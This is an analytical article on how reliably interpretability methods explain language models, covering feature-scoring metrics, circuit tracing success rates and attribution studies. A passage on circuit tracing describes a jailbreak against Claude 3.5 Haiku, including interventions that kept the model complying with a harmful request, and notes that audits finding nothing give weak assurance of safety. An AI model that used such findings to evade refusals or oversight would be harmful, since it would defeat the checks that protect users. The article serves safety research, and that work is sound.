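Researchers have checked whether the language model is a reasonable judge. *C²R* (2026), which tests a new way of training sparse autoencoders, scored 128 features per autoencoder with GPT-5-mini. The model's judgements matched those of humans 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-5-mini's scores also correlated with GPT-5's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. These checks support using the model in place of a person, but they do not show that the descriptions are right, since a person who reads a wrong description will tend to make the same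 wrong predictions. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, also warns that crowdsourced human evaluations typically look only at the texts with the highest activation, which makes their results unreliable.

### What recent samples found

Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 random features from their standard autoencoder. The average score was 0.90, which on its own suggests that most features have a good description. But they also trained an autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values, and its features averaged 0.88.

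This comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because directions that stay "close" to their random start still have considerable room to learn. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is identical and 0 is at right angles. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start. The part of the autoencoder that determines when each feature fires also trained freely.

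In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed this second part at random, so the autoencoder learned only each feature's firing threshold and the direction it writes. About 30% of the features still scored above 0.7, so a study using that cutoff would count them as interpretable even though what they respond to was largely random. Sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights can also score surprisingly close to those trained on real models, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

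A high score means that a description predicts when a feature fires. These baselines show that a feature can score highly even if the autoencoder has not found a concept that the model uses.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the share of features counted as interpretable depends heavily on the threshold. Boltz-1 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The researchers sampled 150 features and kept the 141 that passed a screen for how densely they fire. They tested each with an intruder task, in which a judge sees four examples on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

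The paper counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. The released code also records whether the judge did significantly better than guessing (p < 0.05), a weaker standard that 61 of the 141 features (43%) met. For a feature with 24 trials, the fewest in the study, nine correct answers would meet the weaker standard, while the paper's definition requires twelve. Every feature that meets the paper's definition also meets the weaker standard, so at most 43% of the features are interpretable by that definition.

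| Study | Cases | Judge | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | All 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Score of at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| Bricken and colleagues | 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, one-layer model | One blinded researcher | Above 8 out of 14 | At least half of feature intervals (median 12); median neuron 0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, standard autoencoder | 200 live features, Gemma-2-2B | GPT-4o-mini | None (average accuracy) | 0.90 |
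| Korznikov and colleagues, random firing patterns | 200 live features, Gemma-2-2B | GPT-4o-mini | Above 0.7 | About 30% |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 141 screened features, Boltz-1 | Intruder test | Better than guessing (p < 0.05) | 43% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because their scores measure different things. A score of 0.8 in the first row measures how well predicted activation levels follow the real ones, while 0.8 in the third would mean 80 correct yes-or-no answers out of 100. Predicting exactly how strongly a neuron fires on each token is much harder than predicting whether it fires on a text at all.

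### Which features count

Almost every study removes some features before it starts counting. Dead features are the most common exclusion, and in large dictionaries they can be the majority. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the share of features that never fired in the sample of 10 million tokens rose steeply with size:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features that fire (approximate) |
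|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

If every live feature in the largest dictionary had a perfect explanation, the success rate would be 100% of live features but only 35% of all learned features. In the smallest dictionary, the two rates would differ by 2 percentage points. Only 0.1% of features were dead in the dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained in the standard way, but that dictionary had only 73,728 features, so better training may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

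Leaving out dead features makes sense if we want to know how much of a model's activity has an explanation, because a feature that never fires plays no part in that activity. But researchers define "dead" differently. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, counted a feature as dead if it fired fewer than about 15 times in 5 million tokens. A feature that fires once every 500,000 tokens would fire 10 times on average in that sample, so it would count as dead. Templeton and colleagues would almost certainly have counted it as live, and so would Korznikov and colleagues, who set their limit at one token in a million.

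Rare features can also be less interpretable, in which case leaving them out raises the rate. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead features and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million, together 11% of the 4,096 features. Their impression was that almost none of the very rare features are interpretable. If none of the 460 excluded features had a usable explanation, a rate of 90% among the rest would fall to 80% for the whole dictionary.

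Some filters remove more than silent features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) drew 100 random features for each method from what it calls the pool of interpretable features, meaning those that passed filters for activation and for the number of contexts in which they appear. Its average therefore describes only features that passed these filters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) started with more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain after filtering. A reader who sees only "100 features" would not know how many candidates had been removed.

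The share of features that are interpretable also depends on whether they are counted equally or weighted by how often they fire. For example, a dictionary might have 900 interpretable features that each fire on one token in 10,000, and 100 uninterpretable features that each fire on one token in 100. Counted equally, 90% of the features are interpretable. But the interpretable features together fire an average of 0.09 times per token and the others once per token, so only about 8% of firings come from interpretable features. Someone using this dictionary to explain what the model does on a given text would mostly meet features they couldn't interpret.

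The Boltz-1 study suggests that this problem can occur in practice. Its sample came from features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. The researchers had first tried a band of more frequently firing features and found that almost none were clearly interpretable. The 43% therefore describes the band they sampled, and the rate for the whole dictionary could be quite different. In the one-layer model, by contrast, the rarest features were the ones that made no sense. Weighting features by how often they fire could therefore lower the rate for Boltz-1 and raise it for the one-layer model.

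Researchers can also weight features by how strongly they fire. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour, and reports both the share of active features that are relevant to that behaviour and the share of total activation that comes from them. If 5 of 100 active features were relevant but accounted for 30% of the activation, the two figures would be 5% and 30%. The paper excludes unlabelled features from both the relevant features and the total. Doing the same when calculating the share of features that are interpretable would assume that unlabelled features are as interpretable as labelled ones, which seems optimistic if some lack a label because nobody could write one.

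A dictionary can have a high rate of interpretable features and still lack most of what the model represents, because none of these rates counts concepts for which the dictionary has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested coverage more directly, using artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they trained recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, mostly the frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features fired independently of one another, which may not be true of features in real models.

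### Labels that are true but too broad

A wrong description of a feature could earn a high score. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled an addition feature as "the sum ends in 5", when it actually detects a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so all the examples fit the label.

We can work out how this label would do in an automated test if we assume that the feature fires on exactly these sums. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, and the feature fires on only 200 (20%) of those. The label therefore predicts activity on 800 sums where the feature does not fire.

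Now suppose we test the label on 50 sums where the feature fires and 50 random sums where it doesn't. The judge gets the first 50 right. Of the 9,800 sums where the feature doesn't fire, only 800 end in 5, about 8%, so the judge should make around four mistakes on the second 50. The expected score is 0.96. If the second 50 were texts from ordinary web pages instead of sums, the score would be close to 1, because hardly any of them would contain an addition problem.

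If the silent examples were instead 50 sums that end in 5 but do not activate the feature, the judge would get all of them wrong and score 0.5, the same as guessing. A random set of silent texts rarely contains such near misses, so this kind of test is weak at detecting descriptions that are too broad.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature fires) from sensitivity (whether the feature fires when the concept is present). The label "the sum ends in 5" has perfect specificity but only 20% sensitivity. They measured specificity for their example features but found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. Their ratings could therefore miss the error that Ameisen and colleagues found in their own arithmetic labels.

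Weighting the test texts by how common they are in real data penalizes broad descriptions for their false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues tried this, many of their features' scores fell close to zero. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and its description also wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000. The false alarms would hardly affect the score in a balanced test, but in real text there would be 100 of them for every correct prediction, so about 99% of the predicted firings would be wrong.

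Bricken and colleagues did not use the weighted score as their main measure because it favours descriptions that are too narrow, the opposite of the balanced test's bias. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so a description can score well by almost always predicting inactivity. The two tests can therefore rank the same descriptions differently, and neither ranking is simply correct.

### Do high-scoring explanations hold up?

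Overly broad explanations were already a known problem in OpenAI's neuron study. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with noticing it first. They also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the explanations only describe a correlation.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues treated each of these explanations as a claim that could be false and tested it in two ways.

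The observational test checks whether a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. If the explanation is "days of the week", for example, the neuron should fire on "Tuesday" and "Sunday" but not on "March". Failing to fire on "Sunday" would suggest that the explanation is too broad, and firing on "March" would suggest that it is too narrow. This is a stricter standard than agreement on a sample of strongly activating and random texts, because the researchers choose test cases to check the specific explanation.

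The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. If it does, changing the neuron's activity should change how the model handles days of the week. A neuron could pass the observational test and fail this one if it responds to the concept but the rest of the model barely uses it.

Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. The 0.3% for GPT-2 XL is thus the share of neurons whose explanations passed GPT-4's test, and some might fail a stricter one. The causal result is harder to interpret because a model can spread a concept over many neurons, so changing one may have little effect even if its description is accurate. The study tested neurons, and features from a sparse autoencoder might do better.

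At least some features can pass both kinds of test. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that respond to code and found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt". They then tried examples that could disprove their first guess about what it represents. The feature fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it does not respond to typos in general. It also fired on code errors that are not typos, such as division by zero and invalid inputs. They settled on "errors in code" as the description, but noted that they had not shown that the feature fires on all such errors.

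The team also tested the feature's effect. When they set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message, and when they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is much better evidence than an automated score, but it required a series of experiments designed for one feature. The team found that feature by searching for one that responds to code, so its success doesn't show how many randomly chosen features would pass the same tests.

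## How often does circuit tracing give a satisfying explanation?

Researchers can trace any prompt they think of, so circuit tracing has no fixed list of cases like the list of features in a dictionary. To calculate a success rate, they have to record every attempt.

The main published figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method therefore fell short on roughly three prompts in four, even for the team that developed it. They give the figure in a single sentence without the counts behind it, and say that the share is difficult to quantify precisely.

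### What "about a quarter" leaves out

The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of successes. A team could truthfully write "about a quarter" after 5 successes in 20 prompts or 50 in 200, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 9% to 49% in the first case and about 19% to 32% in the second. Both intervals are also valid only if the prompts were a random sample from some wider set, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were.

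Lindsey and colleagues don't describe how they chose the prompts, and their choice could have raised or lowered the success rate. A team that avoids prompts its tool handles badly will succeed more often, and the companion paper on methods concentrated on behaviours where attention is not the interesting part. A team looking for noteworthy mechanisms may also try difficult prompts and fail more often than someone who traces simple factual questions.

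The success rate depends on the mix of prompts, so it may not apply to a researcher who studies a different mix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tracing works on 40% of factual questions and 10% of everything else, and that a team tries equal numbers of each. The team would report 25%, but a researcher who studies only factual questions should expect 40%, and one who never studies them should expect 10%.

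For one case study, Lindsey and colleagues generated graphs for 200 harmful requests from an existing dataset, Sorry Bench, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. They found several dozen that were consistently influential when the model refused. If they had also counted how many of the 200 graphs explained the refusal, they would have had a success rate.

We also don't know which version of the tool the figure applies to. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with between 300,000 and 30 million features, and the larger ones were better. If the prompts "tried" include early attempts with smaller transcoders, the final version may succeed on more than a quarter of prompts.

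Lindsey and colleagues judged their own results, and they do not define "satisfying insight". They say that even in the successful cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the term means much less than a full explanation. They also say they tried to run validation experiments only after they had identified their case studies. This order stops the test results from influencing which cases they pick, but a prompt may have counted as insightful before anyone had tested the explanation. If so, the share of prompts with a confirmed explanation could be lower than a quarter.

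Their warning about a "biased sample", which they attribute to the limitations of their tools, applies only to the published case studies. The one-quarter success rate is meant to account for the failures too, so it corrects for the selection of examples, but only as far as the prompts tried are representative of those a reader cares about.

A low success rate matters most when researchers want to use the method to rule something out. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they examined a model and found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because they might well have missed the problem. An invented calculation illustrates this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

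(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

The real detection rate could be higher than a quarter, because an auditor can trace many prompts, or lower, because a dangerous mechanism may be harder to trace than an ordinary one.

### Planned words in half of the poems

In a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme in this couplet.

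Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. They suggest this may be because the transcoder had no features for the planned words or because the model does not always plan.

These two reasons have very different implications. If the transcoder lacks a feature, the method has failed to detect a real mechanism. If the model did not plan, the method has correctly found nothing. Suppose the model plans in a share p of poems and the transcoder captures the plan in a share d of those. The observed share is then

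p × d ≈ 0.5.

If every planned-word feature the team found reflects a real plan, the model planned in somewhere between half and all of the poems. The figure can't narrow that range because the transcoder could have missed anywhere from none to half of the plans.

Missing features are a plausible explanation, since even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many of the London boroughs. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by choosing poems whose rhyming words already have a known feature in the transcoder. If that feature were inactive at the line break, this would be better evidence that the model had not planned the word.

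The success rates of one half and one quarter are also based on different standards. To count a poem as a success, the team had to find features for a planned word, which is easier than explaining how the model wrote the line. So the higher rate doesn't show that tracing works better on poems than on other prompts.

### Where the graphs fall short

Circuit tracing fails to explain some prompts because the important computation happens in attention. One counterexample from Ameisen and colleagues is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Language models can do this with induction heads, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Here, an induction head would find the first "Aunt" and copy "Sally".

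The graph has arrows from features for the first "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another, which is the whole mechanism. Older methods could explain this behaviour in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be a step backwards here.

The multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has the same gap, but the researchers could not easily guess what was missing. In a separate investigation, they found three features that seem to fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They proposed a mechanism that works through attention but describe much of it as conjecture.

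Attention can also hide part of the mechanism in a case that counts as a success. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku starts to comply, then begins its next sentence with "However" and refuses to continue. The graph suggested that features marking a new sentence help trigger the switch to refusing.

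The researchers set the new-sentence features to zero in two experiments. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly dropped the word "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The features therefore seem to matter for the refusal, but mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out. A reader who saw only the first experiment would conclude that the model can refuse without them.

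Error nodes cause a different kind of failure, as in the scrambled request for malware. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for their small 18-layer model, but average error is a poor guide to error on unusual prompts. Unusual prompts are a particular problem for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write text that looks nothing like ordinary prose.

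Inactive features cause failures that are harder to notice, and the jailbreak is again a good example. The model does not refuse immediately after writing the word that reveals what the request is about. The graph does not explain why, because it shows only active features.

Lindsey and colleagues looked through individual features by hand and hypothesised that the model had recognised the dangerous word but had not yet connected it to the user's request. They tested this by activating a feature for the combination of the two, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. The team found an explanation, but through experiments that went beyond the graph. Whether such a prompt belongs in the quarter counted as satisfactorily explained depends on how much of the insight the graph must provide.

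The replacement model has tens of millions of inactive features, so researchers need some idea of which to examine. Comparing pairs of similar prompts helps, as with the known and invented Michaels, but only when researchers can think of the right comparison. Relying on such comparisons loses some of the method's main advantage, which is that researchers can explore a graph without a hypothesis.

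We may also learn little about other prompts from a readable graph. For example, the twelve "during" prompts had no feature in common. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as their transcoders grew. A smaller transcoder might produce more general features, but it would leave more of the model's computation in error nodes.

Neither paper reports how many failures had each cause, so we can't estimate how much the success rate would rise if researchers solved the problem of attention or trained better transcoders.

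### How much of the computation a graph captures

Researchers can score every graph automatically, without anyone judging whether it is satisfying. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through features, without ending at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence as follows:

1. They ignore the signs of the arrows, so that an arrow that suppresses its target counts as much as one that excites it.
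2. They rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1.
3. They multiply the rescaled strengths along each path to get the strength of the path.
4. They add up the strengths of all the paths between two nodes.

If A is the matrix of rescaled arrows, the total influence between every pair of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct arrows, the second covers paths with two arrows, and so on. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. If the graph has several candidate next tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability.

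Take a graph with one feature. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.6 of its own input from the prompt and 0.4 from another error node. The only path from the prompt to the output runs through the feature, so the replacement score is

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The remaining 0.58 comes from error nodes, 0.3 of it directly and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 through the feature.

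The completeness score gives more partial credit. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the example, the share is 0.7 for the output and 0.6 for the feature. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, the score is

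(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.66.

The replacement score is lower for longer chains because the losses to error nodes compound at every step. If each node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and the rest from an error node, a path of one step keeps 0.8 of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 0.41. The completeness score would be 0.8 in both cases.

This difference appears when Ameisen and colleagues compare two types of transcoder, each with 10 million features, on the 18-layer model. A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer, unlike a cross-layer one.

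| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The paper lists the scores beside links to single example graphs, so they may describe those graphs and not the average prompt. The completeness scores are almost the same, so path length probably accounts for much of the difference in replacement scores. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), which is close to the replacement scores. The agreement may be partly luck, because the path lengths and the scores come with different example graphs.

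Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they are not always more accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph with the shorter path represents it less faithfully.

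A replacement score of 0.61 is a share of influence within graphs, not the share of prompts that have a satisfying explanation. A graph can score well without explaining anything. Because the scores take attention patterns as given, the "Aunt Sally" graph could in principle score close to 1 while leaving out the entire mechanism. The scores also count every feature as explained, even those that nobody can interpret.

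A low score also does not rule out insight. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs with many error nodes, because the errors did not block the paths they cared about. They use the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does poorly, but say they do not treat the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise. The figures in the table are also for the 18-layer model, whereas the one-quarter figure is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error.

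The replacement model chose the same next token as the 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. This figure is based on counting cases, so it looks more like a success rate. But two models can agree on a token for different reasons, and they can agree without anyone understanding either of them. Matching the token is also a demanding test, because one error anywhere in the replacement model's computation can change the output. A graph includes error nodes that correct for such mistakes, so it can be informative even where the uncorrected replacement model gets the token wrong.

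### Whether the arrows match the original model

Both scores describe the replacement model. To check the arrows against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with what happened to the second when they ablated the first (removed its contribution). The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which connections matter most.

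A pooled correlation of 0.72 doesn't measure how often graphs are accurate, so it is not the same as a 72% success rate. It could come about because every graph is moderately accurate, or because most are very accurate and a few are badly misleading. The difference matters a lot to someone with a single graph to interpret.

The researchers also tested the replacement as a whole. They made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the version with error nodes that the graph describes, and compared the results at later layers. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size that point in slightly different directions, with a similarity of 0.8, would have an error of

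2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4,

so these figures are what we would expect if the replacement gets the size of an effect about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

The discrepancies compound over further layers. The predicted direction of the effects gradually becomes less accurate, and their predicted size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model does not recalculate a normalisation step that keeps activity in the original model within a certain range. They conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it.

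This suggests that an explanation with many steps deserves less trust than one with few, even if each step looks convincing. It also makes tests on the model's final output more valuable. For example, the swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" worked in the original model, regardless of any errors that had built up in the replacement model.

### What other teams found

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of work with attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on one company's software or model. The graphs were "generally sensible", with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces, but "generally" does not specify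 how often they were. The review also says the behaviours studied in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The review also confirms that error nodes are a problem beyond scrambled text. It reports that in many cases, error nodes are so common in a graph that researchers can't trace the important circuits. It doesn't give the share of these cases either.

By then, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of open models, but that count doesn't show how many were useful. The site could measure a success rate on the prompts people actually try by asking users whether each graph explained what they wanted to know, although users who learned something might be more likely to reply.

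Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues systematically measured replacement scores on 260 prompts to compare transcoder designs on GPT-2. The scores are suitable for comparing designs because each design was tested on the same prompts, but since those prompts were curated, the scores are less reliable for predicting how well any design would do on ordinary text.

Their comparisons also show that one measure of quality can improve without another improving. Adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders made them reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, but in general did not improve their replacement scores. Training the whole replacement further brought its predictions closer to those of GPT-2, but did not improve the replacement score either. A better result on one of these measures is therefore only weak evidence that the explanations will be more satisfying.

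A graph can also count as a success on one prompt but miss the model's general mechanism. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers as a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. The attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover this structure. They contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The review attributes such gaps to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

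Testing circuit tracing on behaviours that researchers already partly understand lets them compare the graph with what they know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small, which tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

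Goodfire built a graph for that single prompt. For each of the ten most likely outputs, it took the 16 features with the strongest arrows, for up to 160 distinct features. The team then studied these features on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years, and presented a hand-picked subset with clear or interesting interpretations.

Several of these features promoted larger numbers. However, one promoted much the same large numbers whatever the year in the prompt, so it would favour 62 even after 1790, which would make the war end before it began. Another contributed only when the prompt's year ended in a number from 6 to 14. The neurons in the earlier study had adjusted to the starting year more systematically. Goodfire thinks the results validate the method's ability to find interesting structure, but also hint that transcoders may divide up a computation differently from the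 original model. Because the study has only one graph, it can't show how often either outcome would occur.

Researchers have since tried to fix some of the method's known failures. The review describes one extension that accounts for attention and another that uses a different kind of replacement for the MLP layers. According to the review, nobody had yet reproduced either on open models. The attention extension fills in the missing steps in selected examples, so it should turn at least some failures into successes.

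No team appears to have published an update to the one-quarter success rate, with or without this extension. Some studies have published outcomes for every prompt in a narrower set, but they don't measure the same thing. To find out how much the extension helps, a team would need to retrace all the original prompts, including the three quarters that failed, and judge the new graphs by the same standard. Outsiders can't do this because Lindsey and colleagues published neither the list of prompts nor the standard.

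## What do studies find when they count every case?

Some studies publish the full set of cases they started with, so readers can calculate a success rate and choose its denominator. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks and tried to explain them. Their counts imply that they explained roughly two thirds of the wrong answers they analysed, but only about one in seven of all those they collected.

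### From 926 failures to 196 clean cases

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and prefers the token with the highest one. Tan and colleagues take the first token at which an answer goes wrong, pair it with a better alternative, and calculate the gap:

Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(better token).

They then work backwards through the model and divide this gap among the tokens of the prompt and the model's internal states. A token's share is positive if it pushed the model towards the mistake and negative if it pushed the other way. The technique doesn't need a trained dictionary of features, so it can handle much longer prompts than circuit tracing usually does. The prompts from GAIA2, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, average more than 12,000 tokens.

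In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. A heat map of the prompt shows that the word "commas" does not make this mistake less likely in the smallest model, though it clearly does in a larger one.

The method needs the first wrong token in an answer and an alternative that puts the answer back on a correct course when it replaces that token. Four language models each propose the first wrong token, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree. The model must also have favoured the wrong token over the alternative by odds of at least 2.7 to 1, which corresponds to a gap above 1. About 196 of the 926 failures met these conditions.

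Requiring a working alternative removed about two thirds of the failures on both GAIA2 and IFEval, a test of following instructions. On EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, the team excluded 43.3% of failures because it could not identify the first wrong token. A program can fail because its whole approach is wrong, in which case there may be no single token that caused the failure.

The researchers never applied the method to the excluded cases, so these exclusions do not show that it failed. However, someone trying to debug a model would face all 926 failures, and the remaining cases are probably easier to explain, since changing one token fixes them. The strict filter might not be necessary, because when Tan and colleagues tried other alternatives for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same.

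### How many did they explain?

Tan and colleagues sort each clean case into one of three categories: the heat map alone reveals the cause, an attribution graph reveals it when the heat map doesn't, or neither does. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone was enough in most cases. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a substantial share of cases remained unexplained even with the graph.

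We can estimate success rates from the paper's tables on annotator agreement. One table gives the number of cases the annotators sorted into the three categories, and another gives the number of explained cases they then sorted by type of mistake.

| Benchmark | Failures | Clean cases | Explained, of cases in the agreement tables | Implied share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 55 (20.8%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 18% |
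| GAIA2 | 300 | 51 (17.0%) | More than half, from the text | 9% to 17% |
| MATH | 91 | 37 (40.7%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 13% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 53 (19.6%) | 36 of 53 (68%) | 13% |

If the other clean cases turned out similarly, the team explained between 62% and 74% of clean cases, or between 13% and 16% of all failures. The method looks more than twice as successful on code as on mathematics when we count only clean cases, but almost equally successful on both when we count all failures. This is because the filter removes a smaller share of the mathematics cases, and the analysis then fails on a larger share of those that remain.

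These are estimates because the published counts don't fully agree. An appendix on graph structure refers to "all 57 clean failure traces" from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, but the main counts imply about 145 for those benchmarks. The 57 may be a first batch. They include 19 EvalPlus cases, which is also how many the annotators labelled before discussing their definitions. They labelled 34 more afterwards, for a total of 53 clean EvalPlus cases. The heat map did not reveal the cause in 23 of the 57 traces, so it was enough in the other 34 (60%).

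The IFEval figures have two further discrepancies. The listed exclusions would leave 13.5% of failures, not 20.8%. A separate comparison also includes a type of mistake for 20 of the 21 cases, which suggests that the annotators eventually explained more than 18.

The success rate also depends on what the annotators accept as an explanation. At first, two people looking at the same evidence agreed on the category for 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 further EvalPlus cases. The discussion helped, but the 88% figure covers only one benchmark. It also shows only that the annotators applied the same standard, and their explanations could still be wrong.

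Mathematics did worst partly because the graphs are too coarse. Each node combines all the activity at one layer and token position into a single number. In one failure, the model has to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and writes 0 when the next digit should be 1. The mistake lies in how the model calculates the power, not in a neglected instruction that a heat map could reveal. Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

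The same paper reports a 100% success rate on a different test. For 60 randomly chosen failures, the researchers masked the most influential input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens. A simpler method based on gradients needed 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. The technique is therefore good at finding tokens that matter to the mistake, but knowing which tokens matter is often not enough to understand why the model made it.

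### How often do models plan ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require more than the planned-word features that Lindsey and colleagues counted in poems. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

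Their simplest test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". All five did well on the cases that required "a", so a single accuracy figure for both articles would have hidden most of the difference.

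Hanna and Ameisen traced every example and used a fixed rule to identify planning features. A feature qualified if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten top texts. When they turned off these features in examples that a model had got right, its performance on "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples that it had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on cases that required "a", which models already favour.

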